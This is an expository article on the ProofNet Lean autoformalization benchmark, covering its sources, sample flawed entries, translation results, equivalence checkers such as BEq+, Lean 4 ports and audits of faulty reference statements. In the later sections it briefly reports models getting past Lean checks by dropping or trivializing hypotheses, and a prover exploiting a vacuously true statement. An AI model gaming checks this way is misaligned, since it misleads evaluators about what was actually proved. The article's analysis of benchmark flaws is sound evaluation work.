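# ProofNet: a benchmark for translating undergraduate mathematics into Lean and proving it

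## What ProofNet contains and how it was built

ProofNet is a collection of 371 exercises in undergraduate pure mathematics, most of them from standard textbooks. Each entry contains the exercise in English, a proof in English, and a formal statement of the exercise in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built it as a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. It tests how well a system can translate ordinary mathematics into Lean and prove the result there. Developers of AI provers still report scores on it, mostly using versions that other researchers rewrote from Lean 3 into its successor, Lean 4.

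### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in it, and the software checks them. Almost all users build on mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems maintained by volunteers. A user who needs compact spaces or the ideals of a ring, for example, uses mathlib's definition. By 2023 the library was already large enough for Azerbayev and colleagues to extract 90,530 statements from it for one experiment.

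Lean can check whether a statement is well formed before anyone has proved it. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as natural number, set of real numbers, or element of some group, and this check is called type-checking. According to *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), a statement must have correct syntax, apply operations to arguments in their domain, and use the library validly. A line that adds a number to a topological space fails, but 2 + 2 = 5 passes because it is well formed, even though it is false. Lean expects a proof after every theorem, but a user can write `sorry` as a placeholder and Lean will still type-check the statement.

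Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepts a proof only if it establishes the given formal statement. A mathematician who trusts the kernel does not need to read the proof, but someone still has to read the statement to check that it is faithful, meaning that it has the same meaning as the informal one. No component of Lean tests for this. Suppose an exercise concerns every positive integer n, and the Lean version declares n to be a natural number with no further condition. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formal theorem covers a case that the exercise leaves out. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean also stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A statement that overlooks either fact can still type-check, and if it is true, the kernel will accept a correct proof of it, even though the theorem may not be the one the textbook asked for.

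Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, follow a benchmark problem through five steps: the English problem, its translation, a model's attempt at a proof, the kernel's check and the final score. The kernel's guarantee covers only one of these steps, so the English problem may still be wrong, the translation may have changed it, and the software that counts successes may have loopholes.

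Autoformalization means using a machine to translate informal mathematics into formal mathematics. It is appealing because computers can check formal mathematics, but nearly all mathematics exists only in natural language. The hard part is preserving the original meaning, which people also find difficult. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal statements by hand for 50 papers from that journal, and later AI audits found mistakes in the statements for 11 of the papers. For another 7, the audits found that the published paper itself omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

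### The gap in early 2023

Before ProofNet, researchers had mostly tested language models that prove theorems in proof assistants on competition and olympiad problems. These problems can demand a great deal of ingenuity, but they require little knowledge beyond elementary properties of integers and real numbers, some counting, and some geometry. Research mathematics relies on far more. For example, Azerbayev and colleagues note that the Lean 3 definition of perfectoid spaces, an object in modern arithmetic geometry, depends on more than 3,000 other theorems and definitions. They placed ProofNet somewhere between the two, at the core of an undergraduate degree, where a solver has to find relevant results in a large library but doesn't need all of it.

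They also complained that although English mathematics was abundant and mathlib was growing, hardly any text paired informal statements with their formal counterparts. Without such pairs, autoformalization had no standard benchmark, and researchers could not easily compare methods.

### Sources and selection

The exercises come from eight textbooks and one competition.

| Subject | Source |
|---|---|
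| Analysis | Rudin, *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*; Pugh, *Real Mathematical Analysis*; Stein and Shakarchi, *Complex Analysis* |
| Linear algebra | Axler, *Linear Algebra Done Right* |
| Abstract algebra | Dummit and Foote, *Abstract Algebra*; Herstein, *Abstract Algebra*; Artin, *Algebra* |
| Topology | Munkres, *Topology* |
| Examinations | The Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates |

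Azerbayev and colleagues wanted broad coverage of the undergraduate curriculum and a wide range of difficulty. Some exercises need little more than the definitions, while others require considerable creativity. One exercise from Artin's textbook, for instance, asks for a proof that if some power of a ring element x is zero, then 1 + x has a multiplicative inverse. Each exercise also had to meet three conditions.

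Each exercise chosen for ProofNet had to be self-contained, meaning it could depend only on results that undergraduates commonly learn. This ruled out multi-part exercises whose later parts build on earlier ones, and exercises with nonstandard notation.

Each exercise also had to be natural to formalize, which ruled out word problems and exercises that ask for an unknown quantity. A theorem has to contain its own answer, so "find the value" has no direct counterpart in Lean. ProofNet also leaves out Euclidean geometry and combinatorics, because mathlib's coverage of them was less mature. A ProofNet score therefore measures performance on the parts of the curriculum that mathlib already handled well.

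The last condition was that models were unlikely to have seen the formal statement in training. Language models train on internet text, which includes mathlib, so the authors avoided theorems that were in mathlib or seemed likely to enter it. Mathlib favours general, theory-building results, so in practice they chose exercises that apply a general result to a particular case.

This precaution protects only the Lean half of each entry, since the English half comes from some of the most widely read textbooks in mathematics. In November 2024, on the Lean community's chat server, Alex Meiburg gave ChatGPT the opening of an analysis exercise from ProofNet. The model supplied the rest almost exactly, but wrote "a point" where the original has infinitely many points. Poiroux (2024, *ProofNet fix*) replied in the same discussion that a memorized textbook exercise does little harm to a test of translation,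 and that the real issue would be a model that had memorized the Lean statements.

People proficient in Lean wrote ProofNet's Lean statements. They also adapted most of the English proofs from online solutions manuals and wrote a few themselves. In *ProofNet*, a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, Azerbayev, Piotrowski and Avigad presented an earlier version with 297 statements, only 100 of them with English proofs, and no Putnam problems. By February 2023, the set had grown to 371 statements, all with English proofs. Of these, 185 are for validation, on which developers can tune their methods, and 186 are for the final test.

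### Tasks, and the missing formal proofs

Because each entry holds a statement in both languages and a proof in one, the data support four tasks:

- formal proving, from a Lean statement to a Lean proof;
- informal proving, from an English statement to an English proof;
- translation of statements, from English into Lean or the other way round;
- autoformalization of proofs, where the system receives the English statement, the English proof and the Lean statement and has to produce a Lean proof.

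Lean can check answers to the first and last tasks. Azerbayev and colleagues reported results only for translating statements, and their best method translated 16.1% correctly into Lean. They left both kinds of Lean proof to future work because of the engineering involved. The emphasis has since moved towards Lean, and the dataset card for PAug's *ProofNet#*, a later, corrected version, lists only tasks whose output is a Lean statement or proof.

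The annotators' formal statements serve as the reference Lean translations of the exercises, but no entry came with a Lean proof. At release, the statements had not been certified as provable, and type-checking was not enough because false statements can also type-check. A Lean proof would at least have ruled out false statements, and writing one often exposes a missing condition because the proof is suspiciously short. Poiroux and colleagues later found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in Lean 4 versions of the set, and according to Poiroux, a significant portion of the errors appeared to come from the Lean 3 original.

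### A sample entry: groups of order 312

The 2023 paper shows one entry in full as an example, an exercise from Dummit and Foote's section on Sylow's theorems. The exercise concerns groups of order 312. The task is to prove that any such group has, for at least one prime p that divides 312, a Sylow p-subgroup that is normal.

A group is a set with an operation that behaves like the composition of symmetries, and its order n is the number of its elements. A subgroup H is normal if gHg⁻¹ = H for every element g of the group. If p is a prime that divides n and pʳ is the highest power of p that does, a Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup with exactly pʳ elements. By Sylow's theorems, at least one exists, and the number of them divides n/pʳ and leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. All Sylow p-subgroups are conjugate, meaning that if H is one of them, every other has the form gHg⁻¹ for some g in the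 group. So if there is only one, it is normal, as Columbia University's *Sylow's theorems* (2023) notes.

In a group of order 312 = 8 × 3 × 13, a Sylow 13-subgroup has 13 elements. The number of such subgroups must divide 24 and leave remainder 1 on division by 13. Of the divisors of 24 (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24), only 1 leaves that remainder (24 leaves 11). So there is a single Sylow 13-subgroup, and it is normal.

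The English proof in the entry begins with a group of order 351, so it seems to be the solution to a different exercise. It also factorizes 351 as 3² × 13, which is 117, instead of 3³ × 13. This error invalidates the proof even for a group of order 351. If the number of Sylow 13-subgroups had to divide 9, it could only be 1. But it has to divide 27, and 27 also leaves remainder 1 on division by 13, so there might be 27 of them. In that case, the subgroups share only the identity, so they contain 27 × 12 = 324 elements of order 13. The remaining 27 elements are enough for only one Sylow 3-subgroup, which is therefore normal.

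The Lean statement reads as follows, piece by piece.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem exercise_4_5_14 {G : Type*}` | The name of the theorem; G is any type, roughly any set |
| `[group G] [fintype G]` | G is a group and has finitely many elements |
| `(hG : card G = 312) :` | Hypothesis, under the name hG: G has 312 elements |
| `∃ (p : ℕ) (P : sylow p G),` | There are a natural number p and a Sylow p-subgroup P of G |
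| `P.normal` | such that P is normal |

The English statement requires p to be a prime that divides 312, but the Lean version allows any natural number p. Mathlib's definition of a Sylow subgroup does not supply the missing conditions. Mathlib's *Sylow theorems* defines a Sylow p-subgroup of G as a p-subgroup not contained in any larger one. Its *p-groups* defines a p-group for any natural number p, and the theorems that need p to be prime add that as a separate hypothesis. The lemma that any group with pⁿ elements is a p-group does not have this hypothesis.

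This makes the formal exercise almost trivial to prove. With p = 312 and n = 1, the lemma makes the whole group a 312-group, no subgroup is larger, and the whole group is normal in itself. Choosing p = 1 also works, with the trivial subgroup, which contains only the identity. Requiring p to be prime would not fix the statement, because 5 is prime but does not divide 312, so the only 5-group inside G is again the trivial subgroup, which is normal. A faithful version must require p to be a prime that divides 312.

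Rewriting the line in Lean 4 syntax changes nothing, because the definition in mathlib's *Sylow theorems* for Lean 4 has no prime condition either. In Metamath, an older proof assistant, Carneiro's (2015) definition in *ispgp* requires p to be prime, which would rule out p = 1 and p = 312 but still allow p = 5.

Because of these faults, a system can prove the formal statement without Sylow's theorems, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. A system translating the English proof into Lean has to work from a faulty argument about a group of a different order.

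## Translating statements into Lean and judging the translations

Azerbayev and colleagues tested how well the language models of early 2023 could translate mathematics into Lean, using three methods on ProofNet's 186 test exercises. Each method produces a formal statement without a proof, and a human expert judged whether the statement was correct.

### Three methods from 2023

In few-shot prompting, a language model receives some worked examples followed by a new problem and continues the pattern without further training. Azerbayev and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, twelve English statements with their Lean translations, followed by the exercise to translate. They gave six examples to each of their own two proofGPT models, which can take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, compared with 8,192 for Codex.

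The proofGPT models have 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To make them, Azerbayev and colleagues took open models from the Pythia family and trained them further on the proof-pile, which contains 8 billion tokens of mathematical text. By size, over 90% of the proof-pile is mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv, and about 1% comes from formal libraries.

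Prompt retrieval helps a model use mathlib's vocabulary. Codex first drafts a Lean statement from a few-shot prompt. Another OpenAI model converts the draft and 90,530 mathlib statements into vectors, so that similar texts get similar vectors. Codex then translates the exercise again with the four mathlib statements closest to the draft in its prompt. In early trials, searching with the Lean draft worked much better than searching with the English text. On one exercise from Artin's *Algebra*, Codex first wrote `simple_group`, which does not exist in mathlib. One of the retrieved statements contained the correct name, `is_simple_group`, and the new translation used it.

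Distilled backtranslation addresses the shortage of paired English and Lean text. Azerbayev and colleagues used Codex to translate each of the 90,530 mathlib theorems into English, then trained proofGPT-1.3B to translate the English back into Lean. Some of the English was presumably wrong, but the Lean statements the model learned to produce all came from mathlib.

### Type-checking and correctness

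The published percentages match whole numbers of exercises out of 186.

| Model and method | Type-checks | Correct | Correct, as a share of those that type-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, few-shot | 44 (23.7%) | 25 (13.4%) | 57% |
| Codex, prompt retrieval | 84 (45.2%) | 30 (16.1%) | 36% |
| proofGPT-1.3B, few-shot | 11 (5.9%) | 0 | 0% |
| proofGPT-6.7B, few-shot | 8 (4.3%) | 0 | 0% |
| proofGPT-1.3B, backtranslation | 36 (19.4%) | 6 (3.2%) | 17% |

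Azerbayev and colleagues attribute the zeros to the small size of the proofGPT models, which often got stuck repeating the same text. When asked to translate Artin's exercise about 1 + x, proofGPT-6.7B wrote a theorem name that repeated "nilpotent_of" over and over. Poiroux and colleagues later found that four of the twelve examples in the Codex prompt were ProofNet exercises, two of them from the test half, so the Codex score may be slightly too high.

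When translating from Lean into English, Codex was correct on 62.3% of the exercises. Azerbayev and colleagues concluded that it had a good grasp of the meaning of formal mathematics, and that its main difficulty was writing Lean with the right names and types. They also noted that about half of its translations into Lean that type-checked were correct.

The retrieval result counts against this explanation. Retrieval made 40 more statements type-check but only 5 more correct. If names and types had been the main obstacle, at least half of those 40 should also have been correct. Some shortfall was likely, because the exercises for which Codex had failed to produce valid Lean were probably harder than the rest. But 5 out of 40 is far below half, so many of the newly valid statements must have had the wrong meaning.

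The 2023 paper advised using the type-check rate to predict accuracy when grading by hand is impractical. The rate ranks the five rows of the table correctly, apart from the tie at zero, but it is a poor guide to how far apart they are in accuracy. After backtranslation, proofGPT-1.3B produced only 8 fewer statements that type-checked than few-shot Codex, but it had 6 correct translations compared with 25 for Codex.

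Poiroux and colleagues had far more data, with human grades for 65 combinations of model, method and half of the benchmark. They found a linear correlation of 0.655 between type-check rate and accuracy, which they considered too weak for comparing different models. For example, with the same method on the validation half, 89.6% of Llemma-34B's statements type-checked and 29.5% were correct, compared with 65.6% and 44.8% for GPT-4o. They thought the rate might still be useful for comparing runs of the same model.

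A newer model's translations also type-check far more often than they are correct. In *TheoremGraph* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 24 theorems that had just entered mathlib, and it could use Lean to type-check its attempts up to three times. 22 of the translations type-checked, but only 5 were correct. With related material retrieved from an older version of mathlib, 8 were correct.

### What textbooks leave unsaid

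Exercise 6.16 in Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* is to prove that a subspace U of V satisfies U^⊥ = {0} if and only if U = V. U^⊥ is the set of vectors orthogonal to everything in U. In its translation, Codex got three mathlib names wrong, which retrieval might have fixed. Its more serious mistake was to let V be any vector space over any field. Orthogonality needs an inner product, which mathlib defines only over the real and complex numbers. The inner product is unstated in the exercise because the chapter is about inner product spaces. Azerbayev and colleagues call inferring such hypotheses a major challenge, and Codex with retrieval also failed on this exercise.

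The exercise must also assume that V is finite-dimensional. In the space of square-summable sequences, the sequences with finitely many nonzero terms form a proper subspace, yet only the zero sequence is orthogonal to all of them.

Even with the right names, Lean would reject Codex's version of Axler's exercise, because mathlib has no orthogonal complement for a vector space without an inner product. Other omissions leave a statement well formed. Artin's exercise 10.7.4 is about a ring R and an ideal M, a subset of R closed under addition and under multiplication by elements of R. Every element of R outside M is a unit, meaning it has a multiplicative inverse. The task is to prove that M is the only maximal ideal of R. A maximal ideal is an ideal other than R that is contained in no larger ideal except R.

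Codex wrote the hypothesis as `∀ x : R, x ∉ M → is_unit x` and the conclusion as the claim that M is maximal and every maximal ideal N equals M. The formal statement is false, although Azerbayev and colleagues present it as a correct and idiomatic translation. It allows M to be all of R, for example when both are the integers. No elements then lie outside M, so the hypothesis holds automatically, but R is not a maximal ideal of itself.

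The English exercise also doesn't say that the ideal must be proper, meaning smaller than R, though Artin meant this and most readers assume it without noticing. The Lean translation matches the exercise's wording but not the theorem Artin intended, so whether a grader accepts it depends on which of the two they compare it with.

A translation can also go wrong because a mathlib term has an unexpected meaning. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes an attempt to translate a ProofNet exercise about a prime p of the form 4t + 1. The exercise is to prove that a is a primitive root modulo p if and only if −a is, where a primitive root is a number whose powers give every nonzero remainder on division by p. The attempt uses `IsPrimitiveRoot a p`, with a as a natural number. In mathlib this means that a is a primitive p-th root of unity, so aᵖ = 1 and no smaller positive power of a equals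 1. No natural number has this property when p is prime. The translation is therefore an equivalence between two impossible conditions, which is true but unrelated to the exercise.

### Testing equivalence with BEq+

A theorem can be stated correctly in Lean in many ways, so a program can't grade a translation by checking whether its text matches the reference statement. When retrieval made Codex's translations more accurate, their score on BLEU, a common measure of text overlap, fell from 25.1 to 14.8. Human graders can recognize a rewording, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), three people independently judged the same 59 machine translations, and each pair of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of them.

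Another approach is to have Lean prove the translation from the reference and the reference from the translation. Without restrictions, this test accepts far too many translations that differ in meaning from the reference. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the statements that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. Mathlib has proofs of both, so Lean can prove either one from the other without using the assumption.

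BEq, an early method of this kind, restricts the proofs it allows. It assumes one statement and looks for a proof of the other, first by searching the library and then with a language model limited to eleven tactics, the commands that build Lean proofs. The score depends partly on the model that writes the proofs. In *IndiMathBench* (2025), which has 312 problems, Lean accepted 243 of Claude Opus 4's translations as well formed, while BEq accepted 54 with one prover and 67 with another.

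Poiroux and colleagues removed the model and used a fixed sequence of tactics, which gives repeatable results and needs no special hardware. To derive statement B from statement A, their program, BEq+, tries three strategies:

1. It searches for a direct proof of B and checks that the proof uses A.
2. It matches the conclusion of A to that of B, then tries to prove the hypotheses of A from those of B.
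3. It uses A to establish A's conclusion as an intermediate fact, then tries to get from there to B.

BEq+ then repeats the process from B to A. It accepts the translation only if both directions succeed.

To measure how well BEq+ works, Poiroux and colleagues turned the translations they had graded by hand into a dataset, ProofNetVerif. Each of its 3,752 entries has an English statement, a reference statement, a machine translation and a human label for whether the translation matches the English. Humans labelled 1,142 of the translations correct. Of the translations that BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were correct (its precision), but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct ones (its recall). Recall was 62.5% for reference statements under 115 characters and 29.6% for those over 165, probably because long statements contain more clauses to match.

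Although BEq+ misses more than half of the correct translations, its average scores over a whole benchmark follow human scores closely, with a correlation of 0.974 across the same 65 combinations. This makes BEq+ good for comparing systems but not for estimating their accuracy. GPT-4o's best result was 45.1% with human graders and 23.4% with BEq+. Small differences in BEq+ scores are also unreliable. On the validation half, two ways of choosing among GPT-4o's attempts scored 23.5% and 21.3% with BEq+, but 43.2% and 44.8% with human graders.

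### A review of the labels

BEq+ sometimes accepts a wrong translation because its tactics can prove one statement without relying on the other. Li and colleagues describe such a case from Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*. The reference statement is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The machine translation is only that two closed sets with empty intersection are disjoint, which repeats its own hypothesis. BEq+ accepted it because mathlib contains a general theorem from which the reference statement follows.

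Their alternative, SemantEq, allows only certain steps for turning one statement into the other, including rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation from mathlib and changing variables. A program then checks whether the finished proof depends on the assumed statement.

While testing this in October 2026, Li and colleagues reviewed ProofNetVerif test entries labeled "equivalent" and changed 102 of the labels to "not equivalent". Among the 1,303 test entries that ran on their version of Lean, this reduced the number of equivalent pairs from 471 to 369. Two of the changed entries contain the claim that a certain infinite product of intervals is not locally compact, which is false because the space is compact.

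At least eight of the changes reflect a difference in criteria rather than an error. ProofNetVerif's labels record whether a translation matches the English, whereas Li and colleagues judged whether it makes the same claim as the reference. Four of the eight concern an exercise from Rudin, whose ordered sets are totally ordered, meaning any two elements are comparable. The translations assume a total order, but the reference also covers partial orders, so the translations are faithful to the book but not equivalent to the reference.

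| Labels | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SemantEq's search | 100% | 51.4% |
| Original | BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq's search | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 95.8% | 61.8% |

Recall is higher under the revised labels only because the labels changed. A person made every final decision, but 88 of the 102 entries came up for review because Li and colleagues' own programs had failed to confirm them. They did not review entries labelled "not equivalent", so mistakes in those labels remain. SemantEq does slightly better than BEq+ under either set of labels.

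Inspecting proofs matters more as AI provers improve. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to prove each statement in a pair from the other. With two of their four prompts, it produced valid proofs in both directions for about 40% of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. The inspection program rejected all of these, and with the best prompt it confirmed 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. But the program can compare a translation only with the reference, so it will pass a translation that repeats an error in the reference.

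### Accuracy since 2023

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux et al., 2025) reports 45.1% as the highest accuracy on undergraduate mathematics. When GPT-4o gave one translation per exercise, human graders accepted 31.0%. To reach 45.1%, Poiroux and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each exercise, discarded those that failed to type-check and kept the one most similar to the others. They excluded two test exercises that had appeared in the prompt. Of the remaining 184, the number translated correctly rose from 57 to 83.

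Type-checking accounted for most of the improvement here. Picking at random among the statements that passed gave 42.9%. A statement that fails the check can't be correct, so filtering it out never removes a correct translation. The attempts often included a correct translation that the selection step missed. In one experiment, small open models produced a correct translation, as measured by BEq+, for 4.1% of exercises after one attempt and for 40.5% after 1,000.

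Letting a model revise its work until Lean accepts it is riskier, because the model often gets rid of an error by dropping or trivializing a hypothesis, as Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) observe in *SAGE*. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 227 statements from four open textbooks, none of them a ProofNet source. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a search tool and feedback from Lean, and counted a translation as correct if it type-checked and two judges, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated it at least 9 out of 10. 87.2% of the translations type-checked, but only 57.7% were correct. Most of the gain in type-checking came from Lean's feedback, and the judges rejected nearly half of the statements that made up that gain. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections of translations that type-checked. The judges' verdicts also agreed with the human majority on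 54 of 59 translations in a separate sample from another system.

Newer models did much better on the same 227 statements. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted, against 21% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this comparison, rejected 54 translations by the two newer models that type-checked, but a further review found translation errors in only 4. If the other 50 are correct, the two models together were right about 94% of the time. That figure is less certain than the 83% because one of the two models that did the review was Claude Opus 5.5, which had written some of the translations.

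These scores are not directly comparable with the 45.1% on ProofNet because the exercises and judges were different. But they support a 2023 prediction by Azerbayev and colleagues, who called backtranslation "a temporary hack" and expected that prompting alone would suffice once models were good enough.

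## Lean 4 versions and errors in the reference statements

ProofNet appeared in February 2023 with its exercises in Lean 3, about seven months before the first stable release of Lean 4. Lean 4 cannot read Lean 3 code, and mathlib moved to the new version, so testing a Lean 4 prover on the exercises requires translating them. For many statements the change is mostly spelling. In the order-312 exercise, for example, `[group G] [fintype G]` becomes `[Group G] [Fintype G]`. These changes don't fix errors in the statements. Of the two largest reviews of ProofNet's Lean statements, one found errors in about a third and the other in more than half.

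### Four versions in Lean 4

In March 2024, *ProofNet ported in Lean 4* (Vishwakarma, 2024) announced what was apparently the first port. Vishwakarma and Abhijit Chakraborty had rewritten the statements by hand to test their own Lean 4 prover on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released another port later that year with its theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and most papers on AI provers use that one. Poiroux and colleagues examined both ports and describe them as direct translations from Lean 3 with minimal changes.

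In November 2024, Poiroux posted a corrected version for comment on the Lean community's chat server, hoping to avoid several variants circulating. The planned name was ProofNet 1.1, but it became ProofNet#. It changes only the Lean reference statements, so proof scores and BEq+ scores, which can change with the reference, are not comparable with older ones, while scores that don't depend on the references, such as the share of translations that human graders accept, still are.

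The fourth version, ProofNet-Verified, comes from *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML.

Lean 4 also keeps changing. ProofNet# works with Lean versions from 4.7.0 to a pre-release of 4.16.0. According to *ProofNet-lean4*, a page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, one revision of Vishwakarma and Chakraborty's port builds on 4.16.0, but only a newer one builds on a pre-release of 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers often don't specify which version of a benchmark they used, which makes comparisons between their scores unreliable.

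### Rudin's exercise on perfect sets

A new library definition can unintentionally change a problem. Exercise 2.28 in Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis* is to prove that every closed set in a separable metric space can be split into two parts, one perfect (or empty) and the other at most countable. A metric space is separable if it has a countable subset with points arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A perfect set is a closed set with no isolated points, so every point in it has other points of the set arbitrarily close by.

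According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet first came out, so the annotators wrote one into the statement, requiring the set to be closed and equal to its set of cluster points. ProofNet# uses `Perfect`, which mathlib now provides. Ammanamanchi and colleagues present the two definitions as interchangeable on paper but not in Lean, where a prover must show that they agree before using any library theorem about `Perfect`.

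Changing definitions does have that drawback, but here the definitions don't agree. In mathlib, a point is a cluster point (`ClusterPt`) of a set if every neighbourhood of it meets the set, even if the point itself is all they share. The cluster points of a set are therefore its closure, so every closed set equals its set of cluster points. Under the old wording, {0} on the real line counts as perfect, although its only point is isolated. A prover can then finish the exercise by taking the whole closed set as the "perfect" part and the empty set as the countable part.

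With `Perfect`, the statement is faithful but still easy to prove for a system that knows mathlib. The library already contains the result, a version of the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, for spaces whose topology has a countable base, which every separable metric space has, so the proof is mostly a matter of finding the right theorem. ProofNet was meant to exclude exercises that were in mathlib or likely to enter it, but that condition is hard to maintain as the library grows.

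### Three audits and their counts

Three groups have checked ProofNet's Lean statements systematically.

| Audit | What they checked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poiroux and colleagues | The two 2024 ports | Manual passes, a prover whose proofs they read for exploited flaws, and a search for counterexamples | 118 of 371 entries wrong (31.8%) |
| An and colleagues | 367 ProofNet statements | Provability checks in Lean, a language model as judge, and human review | 104 false and 100 more unfaithful (56% in all) |
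| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | The DeepSeek port | Programs that look for known hazards | 82 warnings, 5 certified faults |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | ProofNet# | The same programs | 67 warnings, 1 certified fault |

The lowest error counts come from the strictest standard of proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' programs look for expressions that often go wrong in Lean, such as division (dividing by zero gives zero) and subtraction of natural numbers. They try to prove from the hypotheses that each expression is safe, for example that a divisor isn't zero, and issue a warning if they can't. Many warnings are harmless. A fault counts as certified only if Lean can confirm it, either with specific values that refute the theorem or with a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other.

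All six certified faults in ProofNet are counterexamples. The programs look for counterexamples by trying small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10, which suits competition problems about numbers much better than exercises about groups, rings and topological spaces. Such a search also can't detect a true statement that differs from the exercise, as in the order-312 example. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution against reading their counts as error rates. Their table labels the DeepSeek port "original", although the original release was in Lean 3.

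The gap between 118 and 204 is harder to explain. At least 86 of the exercises that An and colleagues reject were not among the 118 that Poiroux and colleagues counted as wrong. Some of these are probably errors that the first audit missed. Poiroux announced the early fixes with a warning about not being a Lean or mathlib expert, and expected some mistakes to remain. For others, the two groups may disagree about what counts as faithful. An and colleagues call such judgments inherently subjective, and object that benchmarks usually rely on their creators' judgments.

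Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) give an example of one of the stricter corrections in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. An exercise in Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* concerns a finite-dimensional inner product space whose scalars may be real or complex. ProofNet's Lean statement covers only the complex case, while ProofNet-Verified covers both. The omission doesn't make the original statement false, and a reader who sees only the exercise might miss it, because the book states its convention about scalars earlier.

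The number of false statements is less subjective. In November 2024, Rute estimated in *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* that 10–20% of statements in benchmarks without formal proofs, including ProofNet, contained mistakes that made them trivially true or trivially false. An and colleagues' figure for false statements alone is 28%. They also applied their method to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements were unfaithful. They attribute this range mainly to differences in how carefully the benchmarks were curated.

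### Which errors make a theorem easier

If a translation drops a hypothesis from a theorem, the conclusion must hold in more cases. The statement becomes stronger, so it may be harder to prove, and it may be false. Dropping part of the conclusion makes the statement weaker, so it may be easier to prove.

| Error in the Lean statement | The theorem becomes | For a prover, it is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Stronger | Usually at least as hard, and impossible if the theorem is now false |
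| Extra hypothesis | Weaker | Easier, and trivial if the hypotheses contradict each other |
| Missing part of the conclusion | Weaker | Easier |
| Missing condition on something the theorem claims to exist | Weaker | Easier |

The last row describes the order-312 exercise. The condition that p is a prime dividing 312 belongs to the conclusion, which claims that a suitable p exists. Without the condition, more values of p satisfy the conclusion.

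Omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with missing parts of the conclusion and describe both as leaving a theorem valid but weaker than intended. They also incorrectly describe their main ProofNet example of a missing hypothesis, Axler's exercise 3.8.

The exercise takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another space W. The task is to find a subspace U of V whose image under T is the whole range of T, and which shares only the zero vector with null T, the set of vectors that T sends to zero. ProofNet's statement omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

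The result holds even when V is not finite-dimensional. To prove it, extend a basis of null T to a basis of V, and let U be the span of the added vectors. Then U and null T share only the zero vector, and every v in V is a sum n + u with n in null T and u in U. Since T(n) = 0, T(v) = T(u), so T maps U onto its whole range. In infinite dimensions, extending a basis requires the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely. Mathlib also has a theorem that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, with no condition on dimension, so the same short proof works in both cases. The Lean statement is true and hardly more difficult than Axler's exercise, but it claims more, so a grader who requires exact equivalence could still reject it.

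A missing condition in a hypothesis can make a theorem vacuously true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period, but did not exclude 0. Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period in Lean, and no word satisfies the assumption. A model proved the theorem by deriving this contradiction, from which anything follows. Similar cases occur in ProofNetVerif, an offshoot of ProofNet. Of the 102 translations there that Li and colleagues relabelled as not equivalent to their references, four had contradictory hypotheses.

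### How the errors change scores

False statements lower a prover's score because no system can prove them. If 104 of 367 statements are false, even a perfect prover can solve only 263, or 72%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the effect with 20 statements they knew were unprovable, taken from four benchmarks. Two open models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover solved 3 of the 20 and Kimina-Prover solved 2.

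In the discussion of Poiroux's fixes, Rute suggested that the task should have been to prove or disprove each statement. This would have made false statements usable as problems, but it wouldn't have helped with true statements that are too weak.

Reference statements that are weaker than the exercises raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on ProofNet#'s repaired versions of such statements than on the ProofNet originals. The two kinds of error can partly cancel in the overall score, but a system might still get credit for the order-312 exercise without knowing Sylow's theorems and lose credit on another exercise that it could have proved from a correct statement.

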